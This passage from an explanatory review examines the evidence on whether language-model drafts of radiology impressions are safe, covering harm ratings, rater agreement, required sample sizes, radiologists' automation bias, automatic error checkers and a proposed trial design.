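The other radiologists' ratings of extent for the custom model's drafts averaged 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.45. From these figures, the formula gives about four top ratings out of 240 (1.8%). It also gives about four for GPT-4.1 and two for the original impressions. The oncologists' figures imply about four top ratings for the original impressions, four or five for the custom model and at most one or two for GPT-4.1. The impressions' original authors seem to have given hardly any. Rounding in the published figures could shift each count by about one.

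Phadke and colleagues took their harm criteria from the same source as the Stanford study, whose top category was severe harm or death. If the top rating meant the same at Moffitt, a few of the impressions, including some by radiologists, struck at least one clinician as risking severe harm or death. The counts are too small to rank the three writers, but it would be wrong to say the study found no severe problems.

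The other radiologists rated the possible extent of harm slightly higher for the custom model's drafts than for the originals (1.21 against 1.12, P = 0.028). The article's text reports that neither group of radiologists saw a significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions, which doesn't match its own table. The result may still be a fluke, because the study made 42 comparisons of this kind and about two of them would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

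All of these ratings are predictions, because no one followed the patients to see what happened. The raters also read the impressions away from the pressure of a clinic. An impression they considered harmless might delay a biopsy, while an oncologist who also reads the findings might catch an error they considered dangerous. Phadke and colleagues call the low number of high ratings "reassuring but not definitive evidence of safety".

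### How closely raters agree

A harm rating is only useful if another qualified person would give a similar one. At Moffitt, 40 cases in each of the two groups of three went to more than one rater. Phadke and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that the researchers observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect if the same ratings had fallen on the impressions at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A negative value means that raters agreed less than chance would predict. By the standard that Phadke and colleagues use, anything below 0.67 is poor.

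| Rating | Other radiologists | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.67 | – |
| Completeness | 0.30 | – |
| Correctness | 0.03 | – |
| Clarity | – | 0.05 |
| Clinical utility | – | −0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Extent of harm | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Preferred impression | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Radiologists agreed reasonably well on conciseness, probably because GPT-4.1's drafts were obviously longer, but their agreement on correctness and harm was hardly better than chance.

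Raters can agree about most impressions and still have an alpha near 0. Suppose two radiologists each rate the same 40 impressions and each flags two as harmful, but not the same two. They agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%. But with so few flags, flagging at random would produce nearly the same amount of disagreement, so alpha is −0.04. If they had flagged one impression in common, alpha would be 0.48, and if they had flagged the same two, it would be 1.

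The raters at Moffitt may well have agreed that most impressions were harmless, but the low alphas show that they didn't agree on which ones were harmful, and a safety study has to identify those. If one radiologist's flags don't predict another's, a reader can't tell whether a flagged impression has a real defect or whether the unflagged ones are sound.

Phadke and colleagues see the disagreement mainly as legitimate differences in judgement and preference. They deliberately gave the raters no training or practice cases, to capture how clinicians react in real life. This is a good defence of the preference ratings, since there is no correct amount of detail, but it is less convincing for the correctness ratings. If two radiologists disagree about whether the findings put a nodule in the left lung or the right, one of them has missed something. A short training session with agreed examples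 would have shown how much of the disagreement came from different standards and how much from oversight.

Agreement looks better in the Stanford study, but partly because of how the researchers calculated it. For correctness of radiology impressions, Van Veen and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.58, another measure on which 1 is perfect. That figure describes the average of all five readers, which is steadier than any one reader's opinion. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ readers, the reliability of a single reader is

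$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

With five readers and 0.58, this gives about 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.14 for completeness. Several results that supporters of drafting rely on, including Liu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with human impressions, depend on one radiologist's opinion.

Raters also struggle to agree on what counts as a hallucination. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, two trainee radiologists judged 105 summaries that GPT-5-mini had written for patients. Although they had a written definition of a hallucination, they agreed less on whether a summary contained one than on any of the other three things they rated, with an F1 score of 0.46. Two raters who applied that label at random, but equally often, would score about 0.5.

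The raters probably disagreed because of the type of statement they were judging. When at least two of the three assessors (the radiologists and GPT-5) flagged the same summary, the most common problem was follow-up advice that the report didn't contain. One reader may regard "discuss this with your doctor" as an invention and another as a courtesy. Impressions pose a similar problem, because a good one contains conclusions and advice that don't appear in the findings. A published fabrication rate therefore depends on what the raters counted as fabrication. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models and tasks must explain part of that range, but differences in definitions probably explain a good deal too.

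### How many impressions a safety claim needs

Even raters who agreed perfectly would need far more cases than most studies include. If a dangerous error occurs in a share $p$ of impressions, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of $3/n$ is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

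The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the raters at Moffitt had found no severe errors in the custom model's 200 drafts, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, or one draft in 67. A study would need about 3,000 drafts with no severe errors to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and considerably more drafts if it found even one such error.

| Severe errors found | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
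|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

Comparing drafts with radiologists' own impressions takes even more cases. Suppose that 0.5% of human impressions and 1% of drafts contain a severe error. In 200 cases, that would be one error against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 4,700 impressions of each kind. If a study of 200 cases finds no difference in harm, the drafts could still contain severe errors twice as often as radiologists' impressions.

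The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the reports the software will handle later. Moffitt's cases came from four specialists at one cancer centre, so even 3,000 of them would provide little evidence about trauma scans at a general hospital.

Few studies come near these numbers. Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies dated up to June 2024, more than half of them on radiology reports. Twenty used human raters. Most of those that gave a sample size had raters read between 2 and 50 documents, and only two used more than 100. If raters find no severe errors in 50 documents, the upper limit on the severe error rate is about 6%. Six of the 20 studies reported that raters didn't know the source of a summary, and four reported how well the raters agreed.

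*Large language models in radiology reporting* (Artsi, Klang and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the researchers behind the lung-clot study, covers work up to July 2025. Only 15 studies met its criteria, of which 11 were about drafting impressions from written findings and four were about models that write whole reports from images. Radiologists reviewed the output in 12 studies, and the other three relied on automatic scores alone. Fine-tuned models matched experts' judgements better than general ones, but every model in the review produced some hallucinations, misdiagnoses and inconsistencies.

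Studies also differ in what they count as success. Phadke and colleagues criticise earlier work that classed an impression as acceptable if the radiologist found it helpful, even if it needed major changes. That standard could accept an impression that misses a cancer, though it may be a sensible test of whether a draft saves typing.

A large enough study would be expensive for a university but not for the industry. Two radiologists could each read 3,000 impressions in 100 hours, at two minutes per case. Rad AI says its product handles many times that number of reports every day.

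## Whether radiologists and automatic checks catch the remaining errors

All the drafting models studied so far make some mistakes. The companies that sell the software rely on radiologists to correct them, as does US guidance. Very few studies have measured how many mistakes radiologists miss in drafted impressions, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as reading mammograms with a computer's advice. Software can also check a report before the radiologist signs it, but published results range from poor to almost perfect.

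### How many errors reach the patient

The case for checked drafts depends on the share of drafts with a dangerous error ($d$) and the share of those errors that the radiologist misses ($m$). Their product is the share of signed reports with a dangerous error from the draft:

$$e = d \times m$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Drafts with a dangerous error | Missed in review | Errors per 1,000 signed reports |
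|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3% | 20% | 6 |
| Better model, same care | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Better model, less care | 1% | 70% | 7 |

With the first model, 30 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, and radiologists correct 24 of them, leaving six. The better model gets only 10 wrong, but radiologists who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. If they miss more than six of those 10, patients are worse off than before the upgrade. A lower error rate in the drafts therefore doesn't prove that the signed reports are safer.

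Radiologists probably don't miss every type of error equally often, so a more realistic formula adds up the types:

$$e = \sum_k d_k \times m_k$$

Suppose that 1% of drafts name the wrong side and radiologists miss 5% of these errors, while 0.5% of drafts omit something important and radiologists miss 60% of these omissions. On average, 1,000 signed reports would contain 0.5 wrong-side errors and 3 omissions. Omissions would make up most of the remaining errors, although they are half as common as wrong-side errors in the drafts.

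### What helps and hinders the check

Unlike the raters in most of the blinded studies, the signing radiologist has just read the scan. If the draft puts a nodule in the wrong lung, the radiologist has already seen which lung it is actually in.

A draft can also expose the radiologist's own mistakes. Rad AI's *Cutting Impression Dictation by 80%* reports this from Colorado Imaging Associates, a private practice that uses the company's software. According to the practice's president, Sachin Talusani, misstatements in the drafts led radiologists to return to the findings and correct errors there before signing.

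Time pressure discourages careful checking, which uses up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Fluent writing may also make errors harder to catch, because a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

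*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, explains that omissions are a particular problem because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. A radiologist will notice that a draft impression omits a nodule only if they remember the nodule or compare the draft with the findings.

The same review cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about an eighth remained. But speech recognition errors are often words that make no sense in context, which are easier to spot than a well-written false statement.

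### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of automation bias in radiology, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested BI-RADS categories. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

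| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Similar effects occur with other specialists and tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes experiments in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

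Radiologists probably miss a smaller share of the errors in drafted impressions. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about a difficult image, whereas a radiologist can catch a wrong side by checking the draft against the findings, which they dictated before the draft appeared. But real drafts are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so radiologists get fewer reminders to be suspicious.

The experiment closest to checking a draft is a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), in which one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half of the scans from a normal template and the other half from a full draft report. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports and, in half the cases, inserted one to three errors.

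| | Template | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The averages correspond to about 11 errors with the template and 8 with the drafts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging because the signed reports were no worse even though the drafts contained planted errors. But Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors survived, so we can't calculate $m$ from the study. Most of the time saving also came from one reader, whose median fell from 678 to 356 seconds.

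The reporting screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. This can draw attention to possible fabrications but not to omissions. Four of the researchers work for a2z Radiology AI, including a co-founder. They call for a large trial with real drafts.

### The ten-reader study

In August 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study from Seoul National University Hospital on when readers accept a language model's suggestions. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the cases came from a Korean teaching collection and that readers chose from a list of diagnoses. They first worked without help. In a second session, they saw a suggested diagnosis and the reasons for it from one of two set-ups, assigned at random.

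AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that in the accurate set-up, GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the inaccurate one, GPT-4o received the same clinical details but the images instead of the description, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the written descriptions, but the model also changed, so the comparison can't show how much the descriptions helped.

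In the study, readers made good use of the advice more often when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). The model's confidence made less difference to experts. An odds ratio above 1 means that a factor is associated with higher odds of an event, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

The results for wrong suggestions are the most relevant to review. The last column shows how likely a reader would be to accept a wrong suggestion under each odds ratio, if the chance were otherwise 50%.

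| Factor | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Better explanation from the model | 1.71 | 63% |
| More expertise | 0.54 | 35% |
| More confidence on the reader's part | 0.80 | 44% |

A better explanation also made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, so it helped or harmed depending on whether the model was right. In one case, the model suggested that a woman's chest wall mass was synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and described the mass persuasively. Four of the five readers accepted this diagnosis, but the mass was a solitary fibrous tumour. In another case, three of five readers had missed a dangerous fungal infection, and all five chose the right diagnosis after reading the model's explanation.

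This is fairly direct evidence that persuasive text can mislead a radiologist, and that expertise protects against it. It suggests that a specialist checking drafts in their own field is safer than a general radiologist covering every type of scan at night. But teaching cases are harder and more unusual than routine ones, and a drafted impression usually gives conclusions without an explanation. The readers also weren't checking a summary of findings they had dictated themselves.

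The format of the advice may matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment that randomly assigned radiologists to receive either no help or advice from GPT-4 in the form of a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the list were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This finding raises doubts about the FDA's guidance, which treats a list of options more leniently than a single answer.

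### What editing data can show

Companies can easily record how much radiologists change a draft. At Colorado Imaging Associates, radiologists dictated 80% fewer words per impression but spent only 30% less time on impressions. The gap is a good sign because it suggests that they now use much of their former dictation time to read the draft.

Rad AI's *A Small Section on the Radiology Report With Outsized Impact* adds that in about 5% of reports, radiologists return to the findings while reviewing the draft and make a clinically meaningful change. So some radiologists are checking closely, but the figure doesn't show how many other reports needed a change. The company also cites as yet unpublished research at a large academic hospital, where discrepancies in impressions fell by up to 47% in blinded comparisons. If the published study confirms this for signed reports, it will be much better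 evidence than any count of edits. For now it is a company's summary of results for its own product, and "up to" may describe the best subgroup.

Edits are hard to interpret because doctors differ so much in how much drafted text they keep. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists tested a system that suggested text for reports. Two accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions and the other accepted 41%. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a neighbouring field, the live use of drafted clinic notes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% depending on the doctor, and about 15% of the notes had no edits.

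Radiologists can also accept more AI reports as they get used to them. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a test in which five radiologists reviewed AI reports on 756 chest X-rays. During the test, the share they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and the average time per case fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The radiologists may have learned to use the tool better or begun to check less. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, write that the growing comfort "did not necessarily impact" accuracy. They want prospective studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists accept.

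### Large studies of drafts made from images

Much larger studies have compared signed reports with and without drafts, but their software drafts reports from the scan. Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, near Chicago, used such drafts in everyday work. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* covers 23,960 X-ray examinations, half of them read with a draft, and a peer review of 800 examinations. Physics World reports no difference in accuracy and almost the same number of later corrections (17 with drafts and 16 without). This is good evidence against a large loss of vigilance, but a review of 800 examinations is far too small to compare rates of rare, severe errors.

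Aidoc, an imaging AI company, announced a bigger study on 30 November 2026. According to the company's account in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the signed reports without knowing which had started from a draft by First Read, Aidoc's investigational software.

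| Discrepancies likely to matter clinically | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The study was large and blinded, so its result is hard to dismiss, although it is preliminary and comes from the company that makes the product. It doesn't settle whether drafted impressions are safe, because First Read interprets the images and, unlike a text-only model, can point out an abnormality that the radiologist overlooked. These extra findings could reduce errors overall even if radiologists missed many of the mistakes in First Read's drafts.

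### Automatic checks before signing

A second language model could compare the draft with the findings and flag any mismatch for the radiologist. Published tests of this idea mostly used reports written by people.

The most discouraging one is *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, from June 2026. Two radiologists planted one error in each of four copies of 256 reports, and the models had to decide whether each copy contained an error. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 faulty reports and Llama 54.0%. Combining the published rates for CT, MRI and X-ray gives these shares:

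| Planted error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction that affects diagnosis or staging | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 78% | 66% |
| Wrong anatomical location | 68% | 52% |
| Physically impossible finding | 41% | 31% |

The automatic checks did worst on errors that a radiologist would spot at once, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. These misses are less worrying because a human reviewer and a program catch more errors together when they miss different ones. Wrong locations in MRI reports are more serious, since GPT-4.1 missed about half of them.

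Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, report almost the opposite. They tested the open model Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. Qwen3 flagged 99% of these faulty reports, and 90% of its warnings were right. On 300 faulty reports, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists did so for 45% to 67%. That comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, who couldn't see the scans and got no credit for errors they spotted but misclassified.

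The third test, by Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues, falls between these two. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes fine-tuning a Llama model on chest X-ray reports into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score from 0.538 to 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't raise it further. The fine-tuned model and GPT-4 then screened 55,339 real reports, and both flagged the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists checked 200 of these; both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

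### Why the results differ

| Study | Errors | Model | Faulty reports found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* | Planted by radiologists | GPT-4.1, untrained | 66.5% | Not measured |
| RSNA, real reports | Real | Fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4 together | Unknown | 50% to 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Real | Qwen3, untrained | 99% | 90% |

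Part of the difference comes from the kinds of error, because the real errors in Kunming included typing mistakes, wrong units and misnumbered items, which are easy to see in the text. Qwen3 did less well when it had to compare the findings with the impression. It still found 96% of omissions and 93% of contradictions, but a quarter of its warnings about contradictions were wrong.

Training and prompts also matter. The June study used a bare prompt to measure what the models could do without help. Fine-tuning clearly improved the Llama model in Peng's study, although some of the gain may come from the model learning how GPT-4 writes errors. Qwen3 had no such fine-tuning, so that can't explain its higher score.

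The studies are hardest to compare on false alarms. The June study gave the models only faulty reports, so a program that flagged every report would have scored 100%. Peng's team checked only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors both models missed. Only Wang and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed errors, and their figures imply about 5 false alarms for every 1,000 correct reports.

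Those figures need confirmation because they don't fit together well. On a random 10,000 of the reports, Qwen3 had an accuracy of 0.96, or about 400 mistakes. On all 95,582 it made only 644, but if the settings were the same, it should have made several thousand. Its F1 score of 0.94 against the final answers is also surprising, because the two senior radiologists who settled those answers often disagreed at first. Their initial agreement on which reports were faulty was 0.79 on an equivalent measure. Results were also good at a second hospital, but the same two radiologists labelled its reports.

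### Checks on machine-written text

None of these three studies tested impressions written by a model. Junior radiologists wrote the Kunming reports, for instance, and senior radiologists reviewed them. A checker that is good at finding typing errors may do worse on drafts that have no typing errors but contain other kinds.

The closest test is the small one by Zeng and colleagues, whose reviewing model eliminated unsupported findings but didn't reduce the number of wrong descriptions of change over time. The reviewing model was a second copy of the drafting model, so it might have been prone to the same mistakes.

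*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on newer models that wrote other radiology documents, such as follow-up records, for invented patients. Fixed rules and a checking model together reduced the share of attempts with a severe error from 19.4% to 13.2%, but about two-thirds of the actions they blocked were harmless.

If a checker catches a share $c$ of the dangerous errors and the radiologist corrects those, the formula for signed reports becomes

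$$e = d \times (1 - c) \times m$$

where $m$ is now the share that the radiologist misses among the errors left over. Take the invented 3% of faulty drafts and a checker that catches half. If radiologists still miss 20% of the rest, 3 errors per 1,000 reports reach patients instead of 6. But if they come to rely on the checker and miss half of the rest, the number is 7.5, which is worse than having no checker.

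False alarms make this more likely. If the same checker also flags 5% of the sound drafts, 1,000 drafts produce 15 correct warnings and about 49 false ones. Radiologists who learn that about three in four warnings are wrong may start to dismiss them all.

### A trial that would measure missed errors

Phadke and colleagues call for prospective evaluation, and the missing number $m$ suggests what form it should take. A hospital group could run a trial like this:

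1. For each radiologist, choose at random the months in which they see drafted impressions and the months in which they write their own.
2. Have the software write and store a draft for every report, even when the radiologist doesn't see it.
3. Ask auditors who don't know which months used drafts to compare a random sample of signed reports with the scans.
4. Have the auditors count severe errors according to a definition that they have practised applying, then check the stored drafts for the same errors.
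5. Follow the patients for at least a year.

Choosing by month matters because radiologists' vigilance depends on habit. If drafts appeared on a random half of reports, radiologists would keep practising writing impressions themselves, and they might check the drafts more carefully than they would in normal use. A trial lasting a year or more could also show whether $m$ rises as they get used to the software.

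The stored drafts give $d$, and comparing them with the reports signed in the draft months gives $m$. Reports from the other months give the rate of severe errors that radiologists make unaided. The auditors might recognise a draft by its style, so an assistant could first reduce each impression to a plain list of statements.

A trial would need at least the 4,700 impressions per group calculated earlier to distinguish a severe error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and probably more, because reports by the same radiologist tend to resemble each other. Estimating $m$ also takes many drafts, because few contain severe errors. If 1% of 5,000 drafts contain one, radiologists have only 50 to catch. If they miss 10, the estimate of $m$ is 20%, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

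Researchers can't plant dangerous errors in real patients' reports, but they could run a simulation with old scans in which radiologists read the images, dictate the findings and then receive a faulty draft. This would give a first estimate of $m$ for each type of error within weeks. Existing reader studies leave out part of this sequence. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, for example, six radiologists used a model's impressions of 500 brain MRI reports, but they worked from written findings and hadn't just read the scans themselves.

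Following patients would show how often a severe error in the signed report leads to a delayed diagnosis, an unnecessary biopsy or the wrong treatment. The harm ratings in earlier studies were only predictions. These events would be too rare for a trial of this size to compare the two groups reliably, but each one would show whether another doctor had a chance to catch the error and, if so, why they didn't.
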